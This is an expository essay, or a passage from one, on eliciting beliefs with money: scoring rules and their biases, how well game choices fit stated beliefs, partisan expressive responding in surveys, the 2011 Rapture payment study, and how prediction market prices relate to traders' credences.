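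However, the honest report of 70% is a gamble. It pays 91p if it rains and 51p if it doesn't, whereas a report of 50% pays 75p either way. Someone who dislikes risk might give up 4p on average to be certain of her payment, or move her report part of the way towards 50%. Schotter and Trevino give a formula for the size of this effect. The same correction applies to a bet when money is worth more in one case than in the other. If she reports more than 50%, she is richer when it rains, so an extra penny is worth less to her then and her report is too close to 50%. If she values money according to Bernoulli's logarithm and owns nothing else, she should report about 62% instead of 70%.

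As with small bets, the effect almost disappears if she already owns £1,000, so risk aversion shouldn't matter much in a laboratory unless people think about their winnings there in isolation. But reports under the quadratic rule do tend to be too close to 50%. According to *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), economists eventually blamed this on risk aversion and looked for rules that would work for risk-averse people too.

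*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010) introduced the binarised scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in pence. If the woman reports 70%, she has a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports q, her overall chance of winning is 0.79 − (q − 0.7)², so honesty is again best. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so how she values the sums in between makes no difference. She doesn't even need to maximise expected utility, as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

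The binarised rule still assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If it isn't, her best report misstates her belief in the same way a betting rate would. Schotter and Trevino note that Hossain and Okui acknowledge this problem for anyone with a personal stake in the event.

### What people do when they see the payoffs

To find out whether the binarised rule works in practice, an experimenter needs to know what people believe before they report it. In each of ten rounds, Danz and colleagues had a computer pick a red or blue urn and told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then reported the chance that the urn was red, for a prize of $8. A student who has just learned that the chance is 80% has no reason to believe anything else, so any other report counts as false.

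Danz and colleagues told every group that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payoffs. One group saw on the screen how each possible report would affect their chance of the prize. A second also had a calculator that combined the chances for the two urns into one. A third got only a verbal description of how the computer would award the prize, and a fourth was told nothing else about the payoffs. The table covers the rounds in which the true chance was not 50%.

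| What students learned about the payoffs | False reports | False reports that moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Verbal description | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who saw how the payments worked were more than twice as likely to report falsely as those who took the experimenters' word for it. The first group's errors averaged 17 percentage points. A fifth group learned its chances only through feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports across all the urns rose from 22% at the start, about the same as the uninformed group's, to 34% by the end.

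Students were tempted to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believed. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and says so has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70%, the first figure falls to 91% and the second rises to 51%. This looks attractive because the gain is larger than the loss, but red is more likely, so her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. One student wrote that he mostly reported 50% because it gave him a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

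Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same payoffs as pairs of lottery tickets, without asking for any probability. Most didn't choose the pair with the best chance of winning, so the false reports don't seem to come from confusion about the question. A separate test of students' attitudes to risk also didn't predict who would report falsely. The calculator helped, which suggests that some students couldn't combine the two chances in their heads. Others may have wanted a decent chance of winning in either case.

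This bias can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment on gender and competition with 142 students from another university. The students did sums and then estimated their chances of ranking first in a group of four. Among students who didn't see the payoffs, men put their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among students who saw them, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards 50% by reanalysing the original data, so the experiment at the second university is better evidence that the effect is general.

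Every group could win the same prize, so none of this shows that paying people makes them less honest. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complicated payment rules with simply asking, in online experiments where the researchers controlled what participants should believe. They report in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that the theoretical advantages of the payment rules did not always produce better data. Payment probably matters most when people have a reason to say what they don't believe. Unlike a student reporting on an urn, partisans may have such a reason when a survey asks about politics.

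Even if paid reports are more accurate, they may not be better evidence of what people will do. An experimenter could test this directly by paying half the players of a game for accurate predictions about their opponents, then comparing how well the paid and unpaid players' predictions fit their own moves.

### Do people act on the beliefs they report?

A choice is a *best response* to a reported belief if no other option has a higher expected payoff under the reported probabilities. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students at New York University play one game 60 times against the same opponent. Both players chose Green or Red. The first player got 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 if they differed, and the second got 8 points minus the first player's score. The first player should therefore choose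 Green if she thinks her opponent is more than 40% likely to choose it. Before each choice, the students wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each color, and a quadratic rule paid them up to 10 cents for accuracy.

About 75% of the choices were best responses to the reports, compared with the 50% that random choices would have produced. The reports themselves were not especially accurate. On average the students earned $4.26 for their predictions, and could have earned $4.43 by reporting how often the opponent had chosen each colour so far. Yet best responses to those past frequencies matched only about 55% of their choices. The less accurate probabilities were better evidence of what the students believed. (A student who settled on a colour for some other reason and then reported a belief to justify it would also look consistent. Nyarko and Schotter discuss this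 possibility and can only partly rule it out.)

People's choices fitted their reports much less well in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008). Participants played 14 different games with three options per player, and in almost half of them failed to choose a best response to their stated beliefs. But in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2005), 80 students at University College London played ten games with three options each and chose a best response 73% of the time. None of the students had taken part in such an experiment before or came from a field that teaches economics.

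These rates aren't directly comparable, because a player with two options will hit on the best response by luck more often than a player with three. The last column of the table corrects for this. It gives the share of choices that would have to follow the reports if all the others were random. The figure of 52% comes from a survey of such experiments in Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*

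| Experiment | Rate if choices were random | Best responses | Share that follow the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 33% | 52% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel, 2005 | 33% | 73% | 60% |

Rey-Biel offers three reasons why his students did better than those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. He asked how many of ten opponents would choose each option, which may be easier to think about than the probability that one person will. His payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds. The two players' payoffs always added up to £12, so nobody could sacrifice her own money to increase the total. This last reason seems to explain little. The published version of the study, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), also used games with varying totals, and Wolff and Folli put the rate at 65% in those games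 and 69% in the games with a fixed total.

Some of the best responses in Rey-Biel's experiment provide no evidence about players' beliefs. In one game, a player had an option that paid £8 or £9 whatever the opponent did, while the alternatives never paid more than £7, so choosing it was a best response to any belief the player reported, sincerely or not. In the two games where neither player could rule out any option in this way, only 47.5% and 55% of choices were best responses. In these harder games, his students behaved much more like Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's.

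### Why reports and choices disagree

Some people may not have a single number to report. Wolff and Folli imagine a man who bets that his football team will win, thinking its chance is 60%. On the way home he remembers that a striker is injured and lowers his estimate to 33%, and he keeps changing his mind for days without learning anything new. They suggest that people draw a fresh value from a range of possible beliefs whenever they need one. A person's report and choice can then disagree because they come from different draws.

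Wolff and Folli tested this with a game in which a participant chooses one of four boxes and wins €7 if a stranger in an earlier experiment chose a different one. Her best response is to choose the box she thinks the stranger was least likely to pick. In the first experiment, with 55 participants, 68% of choices were best responses, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the second, they asked 58 people how likely the stranger was to have picked each box, waited seven seconds and asked again. For 30 of the 58, the box they rated least likely changed in at least three of the six rounds. The second question mentioned an interest in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged some people to give a new answer. But people were less likely to change their first report if their choice had matched it, as the theory predicts.

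Noise of this kind has a large effect because it enters both the report and the choice. Suppose there are two options, and the draws behind the report and the choice each independently favour the wrong one 20% of the time. The report and the choice agree if both draws are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An experimenter could therefore see a mismatch in 32% of cases. Researchers can correct for such errors by collecting repeated reports, as economists do in research on household investment.

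People can also have a definite belief and still choose badly, especially if a mistake costs little. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a first player who puts the chance of Green at 45% loses an average of 1.25 cents by choosing Red. Wolff and Folli found that choices matched reports more often when the reports implied that a mistake would be expensive. In the last round of their first experiment, participants saw all 360 earlier choices from which the stranger's would come. That should have left them with no doubt about the probabilities, but they still didn't always choose the best box.

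A third possibility is that the choice is sensible and the experimenter has misjudged what the player wants. In one of Rey-Biel's two hardest games, one player could guarantee herself £5 and the other could guarantee himself £7. A cautious player might take the guaranteed sum even if her report implied that another option would pay slightly more on average. Her report would be accurate and her choice would follow from it, but the experimenter would count a mismatch. That game had the lowest rate of best responses of all ten, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the reason was caution or the difficulty of analysing the game.

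Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker instead favour the explanation that the people in their experiment saw a game differently when choosing than when predicting. The participants' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. According to an earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, participants seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. Perhaps many of them had no belief about the opponent until they were asked. If so, their reports may be honest and carefully considered without being the beliefs they acted on.

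If the mismatch arose only because players form their beliefs when asked, asking for beliefs before they choose should remove most of it. In Wolff and Folli's survey, the choices of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players matched their stated beliefs 59% of the time when they reported beliefs first, only 7 points above the other figure of 52%. So forming beliefs on request is probably part of the explanation, alongside noise in both reports and choices.

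### When the question or the payment interferes

Asking people what they believe before they choose may change the choice that the belief is supposed to explain. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found this effect in a repeated game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Asking for predictions changed play only for the player who could win much more with one option than with the other, and it made that player's choices fit theories of belief learning better. Rutström and Wilcox cite a 2000 study by Rachel Croson among earlier findings that asking affects play.

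Nyarko and Schotter tested for the same effect by having 26 other students play their game without reporting their beliefs, and found no sign that asking had changed behaviour. The payoffs in their game were fairly even, so players may have had less to gain from thinking harder about the opponent. Because the effect of asking may differ between games, experimenters can test for it in their own game by leaving some players unasked.

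Paying for both the report and the choice creates another problem, called *hedging*. Suppose a player's choice wins her £10 if her opponent goes left, which she thinks is 60% likely, and a quadratic rule pays her up to £10 for her prediction. If she reports 60%, she gets £18.40 when the opponent goes left and £6.40 when he goes right. If she reports that he will certainly go right, she gets exactly £10 either way. A very cautious player might prefer the certain £10 and so report the opposite of what she believes. In 2010, Mariana Blanco and colleagues found that people seldom hedge unless the opportunity is very obvious.

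Experimenters can discourage hedging by paying much less for the prediction than for the choice. Rey-Biel paid at most £2 for the prediction, compared with £11 for the choice. Wolff and Folli paid for the report and the choice from different rounds, so participants could not use one to insure against losing on the other. In their third experiment, 30 of 110 participants still made the worst possible response to their own reports in at least half of the rounds, by choosing the box they had called most likely. Hedging can't explain this, and Wolff and Folli did not expect it. They excluded these people under a rule they had set in advance, so the 79 who remained in their main analysis were probably more consistent than the group they had recruited.

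## Money staked on political and religious claims

People who answer surveys about politics often care which answer is true. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, cite a survey from 1988, the last year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Perhaps the other Democrats thought it hadn't, or perhaps some of them knew it had and didn't want to give Reagan the credit. Political scientists use the term *expressive responding* for survey answers that are more partisan than what people actually think.

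Paying for correct answers gives partisans a reason to stop choosing answers just because they flatter their party. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Democrat values giving the one that flatters her party at 50 cents. In an unpaid survey, she gives that answer whatever she believes. If a correct answer pays $2 and her credence in the flattering answer is p, she still gives it when 2p + 0.5 > 2(1 − p), or when p is above 0.375. So payment changes her answer only if she is fairly sure the flattering one is false.

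### Paying partisans for correct answers

Prior and colleagues ran two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008, while the Republican George W. Bush was president. They asked for facts such as the unemployment rate, the size of the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. Some randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In the unpaid group, 39.6% of partisans' answers were wrong in their party's favor and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. In the paid group, the bias was 6.1 points. The 5.4-point reduction has a standard error of 2.6, so on this evidence alone the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

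In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) looked at questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree. According to Prior and colleagues, payment reduced the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half.

Bullock and colleagues also tried paying people to admit that they didn't know, and the gap shrank further. To see why it might, suppose someone has no idea which of four answers is right, and a correct answer pays $2. Every guess is worth 50 cents on average, so she loses nothing by picking the one that flatters her party. If "don't know" pays 80 cents, that guess costs her 30 cents. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf between the parties may be "more illusory than real". However, paying for "don't know" can also hide a sincere difference. Someone who gives the flattering answer a 35% chance, and each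 of the others less, does lean towards her party, but her best guess is worth only 70 cents on average, so she should still take the 80 cents.

In 2026 the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 American studies that had tried various methods of reducing expressive responding. On average the methods reduced the gap between the parties by about a quarter, and paying for correct answers reduced it by about a third. PoliSciData, which summarises his review, reports that he wants more experiments on why people give partisan answers, which can't be determined from the size of the reduction.

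### Why payment might change a sincere answer

Few people know the unemployment rate offhand. A Democrat who is asked for it might quickly reason that unemployment must be high because a Republican is president, and honestly report that conclusion. With $2 at stake, she might think for longer, remember that everyone she knows has found work, and give a lower number just as honestly. Prior and colleagues consider both this explanation and deliberate misreporting, and their results fit either. For example, incentives reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics, who are the most likely both to have an inconvenient fact to hide and to remember one if they try.

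If the Democrat was honest both times, her paid answer shows what she concludes when she is careful. But if she votes on the same three-second reasoning that produced her unpaid answer, the unpaid answer is better evidence of the belief behind her vote.

People may also change their answers to match what they guess the researchers will mark correct. A man who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can earn the $2 only by giving the official figure, so his paid answer doesn't show what he believes the unemployment rate is.

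One of Prior and colleagues' results seems to count against this explanation. In 2008 they offered a third group no money but told them that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points in the ordinary group, 3.8 in the paid group and 3.4 in the group given the appeal. This last group had no financial reason to guess what the examiner wanted. But the researchers also mentioned in the appeal that the government gathers economic statistics, and said they wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. A respondent who distrusted the official figures could reasonably have concluded that the researchers wanted those figures.

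The problem is worse for questions on which a respondent rejects every authority the researchers might use to settle the answer. Graham and Yair (2023) studied Republicans who say that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election. Paying them for the "correct" answer would have meant paying them to agree with the researchers, so Graham and Yair paid for correct predictions about future events, whose outcomes nobody could dispute afterward. But a respondent can be sure both that the election was stolen and that no court will ever admit it, and his predictions may then look the same as those of someone who doubts the fraud claim.

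### Answers that respondents must know are false

A few researchers have found questions on which an honest mistake is nearly impossible. In January 2017 the White House press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said*, surveyed 1,388 American adults within days. They showed half of the respondents an unlabeled photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. Among Trump's voters, 15% chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted.

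Carelessness would explain an error rate of 2% or 3%, so roughly one in eight Trump voters seems to have given an answer they could see was false. Some may have been answering a different question. A man who recognised the pictures and believed the press had photographed Trump's crowd too early might have meant that more people came in the end. His answer about the photograph would still be false, even though it expressed a sincere belief about the inauguration. Ross and Levy later repeated the study from Schaffner and Luks's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018) and found the same effect, but smaller. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024), they also concluded that some Republicans had answered wrongly on purpose.

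Schaffner and Luks asked the other half of their sample which photograph came from which inauguration. 41% of Trump voters were wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of non-voters. Some of the 41% may have been sincere, because a Trump voter who had never seen the photographs might have guessed that Trump drew the larger crowd.

Voting records allow another check. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with the official records. Many Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but people seldom forget a method they have used in every recent election.

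### How much of the disagreement is sincere?

Several studies have looked for expressive responding and found little. In 2018 Adam Berinsky published a series of experiments on two rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that members of the federal government knew in advance about the attacks of 11 September 2001. None of his methods for discouraging insincere answers made a detectable difference. In *The Big Lie*, Fahey (2022) found that encouraging people to be accurate about the 2020 election and Covid-19 did not reduce how often they endorsed false claims, and in some cases increased it. Graham and Yair found that asking people to answer honestly about election fraud had no significant effect.

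These results are weaker than they look, because someone willing to lie in a survey may also ignore a request to be honest. In Graham's reanalysis, requests for honesty or accuracy reduced partisan bias about a third as much as payment did. It is hard to say how much of that difference arises because payment deters lying more, and how much because people guess which answer the researchers will score as correct.

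Peterson and Iyengar paid for correct answers and let people first choose which information to consult. Payment had no detectable effect on which sources people chose. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) reports that the disagreements they studied appeared to be genuine, yet Graham and Yair list the same study among those with good evidence of expressive responding. Both can be right, since payment can narrow a partisan gap and still leave most of it. Graham later studied partisan differences in views of the economy after Trump's return to power, and *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that these may be sincere too.

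Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive survey responding*, call the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters limited and ambiguous. That seems too dismissive of the photographs and the Florida records, but the researchers in those studies picked questions on which lying would be easy to detect. The studies show that some partisans misreport, but they don't show how many do so on an ordinary question. The best guess from the payment studies is that most of the gap between the parties would remain under a small financial penalty.

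People can stick with an answer despite a penalty for being wrong, even if they don't firmly believe it. Someone who gives each of two answers about a 50% chance of being right will readily bet on the one that suits her party. In *Measuring misperceptions*, Graham finds that people who give a wrong answer with low or middling certainty are mostly guessing. A brief from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, estimates that about half of those who endorse the claim that the 2020 election was stolen find it plausible but aren't completely sure.

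### The prophecy of 21 May 2011

Harold Camping, the president of the American Christian radio network Family Radio, calculated from the Bible that the Rapture, when God would take the saved up to heaven, would happen on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the May date.

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) noted in *The Economics of Faith* that money would be useless after 21 May if Camping was right. This makes an ordinary bet on the end of the world uninformative, but it allows a choice between payment dates to show what someone believes. A believer can spend $5 before the date whether or not the prophecy is true, while $500 after it is worth something only if the prophecy is false.

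On 8 and 15 May the economists set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and on 14 May they set one up outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they reject attempts to name the day. The economists paid each participant $5 in cash and gave $3 to the participant's organisation.

Each participant then saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. She was asked to circle every amount that she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today, or to tick a box saying that she preferred the $5 to all of them. Coin tosses then decided whether her choice counted. Some participants needed one head, a 50% chance, and others needed four in a row, about a 6% chance. If the choice counted, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. If the participant had circled the amount on that ball, she got a cheque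 for it dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, she got a cheque for $5 that she could cash immediately. Her circles didn't affect the draw, so she did best by marking her real preferences.

Of the 23 Family Radio members in the analysis, 22 preferred $5 today to any later payment up to $500, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait. Among the 29 Adventists, the median participant was willing to wait for $7, and the average minimum was about $20.

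Augenblick and colleagues used the Adventists to estimate how much people dislike waiting. If $7 in four weeks is normally worth $5 today, someone who is indifferent between $5 today and $V in four weeks must put the chance of the world continuing at 7/V. For $500 that is 1.4%, so a believer who refused $500 had a credence in the Rapture of at least 98.6%. For the member who wanted $200, the figure is 96.5%. Nearly all the members also said in the questionnaire that they were certain. *The economics of faith* (2016), the published version, concludes that the members held "extreme, sincere beliefs".

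### Distrust, loyalty and identity

Distrust of the cheques could fully explain the Family Radio members' refusals only if they thought the later payment less than a seventieth as likely to arrive as the Adventists did. The economists had told everyone that the bank would release the money after four weeks, and the Adventists evidently believed them, but Camping's followers may have been more suspicious of academics. If they thought the payment half as likely to arrive as the Adventists did, their refusal of $500 still implies a credence of 97.2% in the Rapture. If they thought it a tenth as likely, the implied credence is 86%.

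Loyalty to the group is harder to rule out. The participants made their choices privately and the economists promised not to publish anyone's answers, so a member who doubted Camping could have circled $500 without his friends finding out. But a researcher had to see the page to pay him, and confirmed the choice with anyone who had circled nothing. The member had also just answered questions about his faith and whether he had heard of the prophecy, so he may have wanted to make a good impression on behalf of his church.

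Someone might also refuse the later money because of how he sees himself. A man who has spent months warning strangers about 21 May might feel that arranging to be paid in June would betray God, even if he thinks June will probably come. This motive doesn't depend on anyone watching, so keeping the choice private wouldn't remove it.

Neither motive would need to be strong, because pretending cost much less than $500. Someone who circled every amount above $5 would receive $79 on average if the choice counted, so a complete sceptic who refused them all gave up about $74. His average loss was $37 when the choice had a 50% chance of counting, and less than $5 with the four coins. For a member who gave the prophecy a 50% chance of being true and disliked waiting as much as the median Adventist, the average loss was about $12 in the first case and $1.50 in the second. If keeping faith was worth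 $12 to him, he would have made the same choices as someone who was certain.

Augenblick and colleagues varied the number of coins partly to test whether the price of a belief affects whether people hold it. In their theory, people can choose to believe because they think that only complete faith earns salvation, and some of them should give up the belief if it becomes more expensive. They found no difference between the two conditions. This is some evidence against a weak form of loyalty, which members should have abandoned more often when it cost eight times as much. But only 23 members were split between the conditions, and the top price was $37, so the evidence is weak.

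The results also depend on who took part, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined. Some thought that the study resembled gambling or was work on the Sabbath, and Augenblick and colleagues reasonably suspect that these were the stricter Christians. But secret doubters would also have had a reason to avoid a test of their faith.

The members' behaviour outside the experiment supports the economists' reading. Several said they had made financial decisions in expectation of the end, such as spending their savings or winding down a business. Followers on an online forum said goodbye to each other as the date approached. Two hours after the predicted moment, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that Camping had misread the time zone and that the Rapture would begin at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had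 forgotten daylight saving time. This looks like the behaviour of people who expected something to happen, although the forum was public and its users may not have been the people in the experiment.

So most of these 23 people were probably sincere in thinking the end was near. The 98.6% figure is much less secure, since it assumes that they cared only about money when choosing.

### Why the believers held out

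Camping's followers gave up money to keep their answer, but many partisans change theirs for a dollar or two. One reason is that the economists recruited people leaving Camping's own Bible study less than two weeks before his predicted date, whereas Prior and colleagues surveyed a cross-section of Americans, many of whom were only mildly attached to a party. A survey of people leaving a rally against the 2020 election result would probably find more partisans willing to pay for their claims.

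The questions also differed in how much thought people had already given them. Most Americans have never had to estimate the federal debt, and people can easily change an answer they made up on the spot. Family Radio members had been thinking about 21 May for months, and many had spent a lot of time telling others about it.

Payment for correct answers also gives a sincere partisan a reason to change his answer if he expects the examiner to disagree with him. Camping's followers had no such reason, because their payment did not depend on what the economists thought of the prophecy. A follower who was certain of the prophecy expected to lose nothing by taking the $5, since he thought he would never be able to spend the money he turned down.

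## Prediction markets and personal wagers

The economists who tested Camping's followers set the terms themselves and learned about one person at a time. In a *prediction market*, thousands of people bet against each other and set the terms through their trades. The usual Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The matching No contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, so if Yes costs 62 cents, No costs about 38. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) notes that presidential election contracts traded near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024, and that news reports often turn such prices directly into probabilities.

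Prices can be read this way because anyone who thinks Yes is more than 62% likely can expect to profit from buying it, and anyone who thinks it less likely can expect to profit from buying No. The first group pushes the price up and the second pushes it down, so the price settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs, at a point that depends on how much each of them bets.

### Whose belief is the price?

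Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price for traders who each have a fixed budget and care only about their average winnings. Such a trader spends her whole budget on Yes if her credence is above the price, and on No if it is below. Suppose everyone has $1 and Yes costs m. A buyer of Yes gets 1/m contracts and a buyer of No gets 1/(1 − m). Every Yes contract needs a No contract to match it, so if a share k of the traders buy Yes, then

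k / m = (1 − k) / (1 − m)

which is true only when k equals m. The price is therefore the share of traders whose credence is above the price. At 50 cents, half of them think the event more than 50% likely and half think it less, but the price is the same however much more or less. If the upper half are certain that it will happen and the lower half are at 49%, the mean credence is almost 0.75. If the upper half are at 51% and the lower half are certain that it won't happen, the mean is just over 0.25. In general, the mean lies between m² and 2m − m². A price of 90 cents is more informative, since it confines the mean to between 0.81 and 0.99.

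Real traders seldom stake everything they have on a small disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier draft of Manski's paper with a model in which traders have Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. A trader with wealth w who buys x contracts ends up with w + x(1 − m) if the event happens and w − xm if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected utility is

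EU(x) = p ln(w + x(1 − m)) + (1 − p) ln(w − xm)

It is highest where one more contract would add as much expected utility in the first case as it would take away in the second:

p(1 − m) / (w + x(1 − m)) = (1 − p)m / (w − xm)

Solving for x gives w(p − m) / (m(1 − m)) contracts. Each costs m, so the share of her wealth that she stakes is

s = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Under the Kelly criterion, a trader with a credence of 0.6 who faces a price of 0.5 stakes 0.1/0.5, or 20%, of her wealth. If her credence is below the price, she buys No.

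Suppose each trader wants a number of contracts proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her credence and the price. Demand for Yes and No then balances only when the price equals the mean credence weighted by wealth. If a tenth of the traders own nine tenths of the money and think the event 40% likely, while the rest think it 80% likely, the mean credence is 76% but the price is 44 cents.

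This result requires that traders have logarithmic utility, that none can move the price alone, and that the event affects their wealth only through the market. If wealth is also unrelated to belief, the price equals the plain mean of their credences. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that with other utility functions the price usually stays within about a percentage point of the mean if credences span only about 10 points. On the eve of the 2004 election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Under a range of assumptions about caution and the spread of beliefs, these figures implied a mean credence between 54% and 59%. Manski's own assumptions put the mean at the upper end of that range, so his bounds are much wider than the likely error.

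Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) answers Manski differently, arguing that a price can be the best available forecast without matching the traders' average belief. That is a good defence of using markets to forecast, but an observer who wants to know what the traders believe still has to learn how rich and how cautious they are.

### From a stake back to a credence

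An observer who knows a trader's wealth can run the stake formula backwards:

p = m + s(1 − m)

A stake of 20% at a price of 50 cents implies a credence of 0.6, so the size of a stake seems to give a specific credence and not just a bound on it.

However, the accuracy of this number depends on how well the observer estimates the bettor's wealth. Suppose a man has $1,000 in his trading account and spends $200 of it on Yes at 50 cents. If the observer counts only the account, the formula gives 60%. If the man also has $9,000 in the bank, he has staked 2% of his wealth, and the formula gives 51%.

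Misjudging a bettor's caution can cause a larger error. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared 1.4 million forecasts from a free football contest with real-money prices for the same games. The prices best fitted traders with a relative risk aversion of 5, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. A trader that cautious with a credence of 60% would stake only 4% of her wealth, and an observer who assumed logarithmic utility would put her credence at 52%. If she staked 20%, her credence would be about 88%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that values of 1 or 2 best fitted the prices of stock options, so an observer can't assume that an estimate from one market holds in another.

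Bettors may also stake less when their money will be tied up for a long time. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets in which language models traded with the same information about an event either four days or two years away. The models committed 75% of their wealth to the near event and 17% to the distant one. People may react less strongly, but anyone using the formula would misread any such reaction as doubt.

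The direction of a trade is more reliable evidence of belief than its size. Manski points out that cautious and bold traders alike buy Yes only if their credence is above the price. The exception is someone with a stake in the event outside the market, such as an importer who buys contracts on a new tariff as insurance.

### How accurate are the prices?

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied the 2024 American elections using data from Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange. They scored daily forecasts by squared error, so lower scores are better. In the presidential race, the four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That is roughly the difference between giving Donald Trump a 58% chance every day and giving him 50%,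 so his victory favours the markets by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The markets also did better in the seven closest states, but those states tend to vote the same way, so they are not seven independent tests. In 24 House of Representatives contests, where trading totalled less than $250,000, a poll-based model beat Kalshi.

Kalshi's price is evidence of what a small group of heavy traders believed. Its traders were 86% male, half were under 30, and those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money. The side these heavy traders took was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, which looks like the expressive responding found in surveys, although some may simply have expected her to win. Party mattered more on PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract. In 2016, registered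 Republicans there placed 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

Prices are also systematically biased. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined over 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. More expensive contracts won more often, but people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Gamblers have long overpaid for unlikely winners, a pattern called the *favourite–longshot bias*. The error varies by subject. In Le's data, a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out, whereas weather prices in the last two days tend to be too extreme.

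Fees make a price less precise as a measure of belief. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an existing offer 0.07m(1 − m) dollars per contract, where m is the price in dollars. At 50 cents the fee is 1.75 cents, so accepting a Yes offer is worthwhile only for someone whose credence is above 51.75%, and a No offer only for someone whose credence is below 48.25%. On a 5-cent contract the fee is about a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the stake. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* begins with a model in which the price equals the true probability. The two remain equal if both sides of a trade pay the same fee, but generally not if the fee is charged on winnings.

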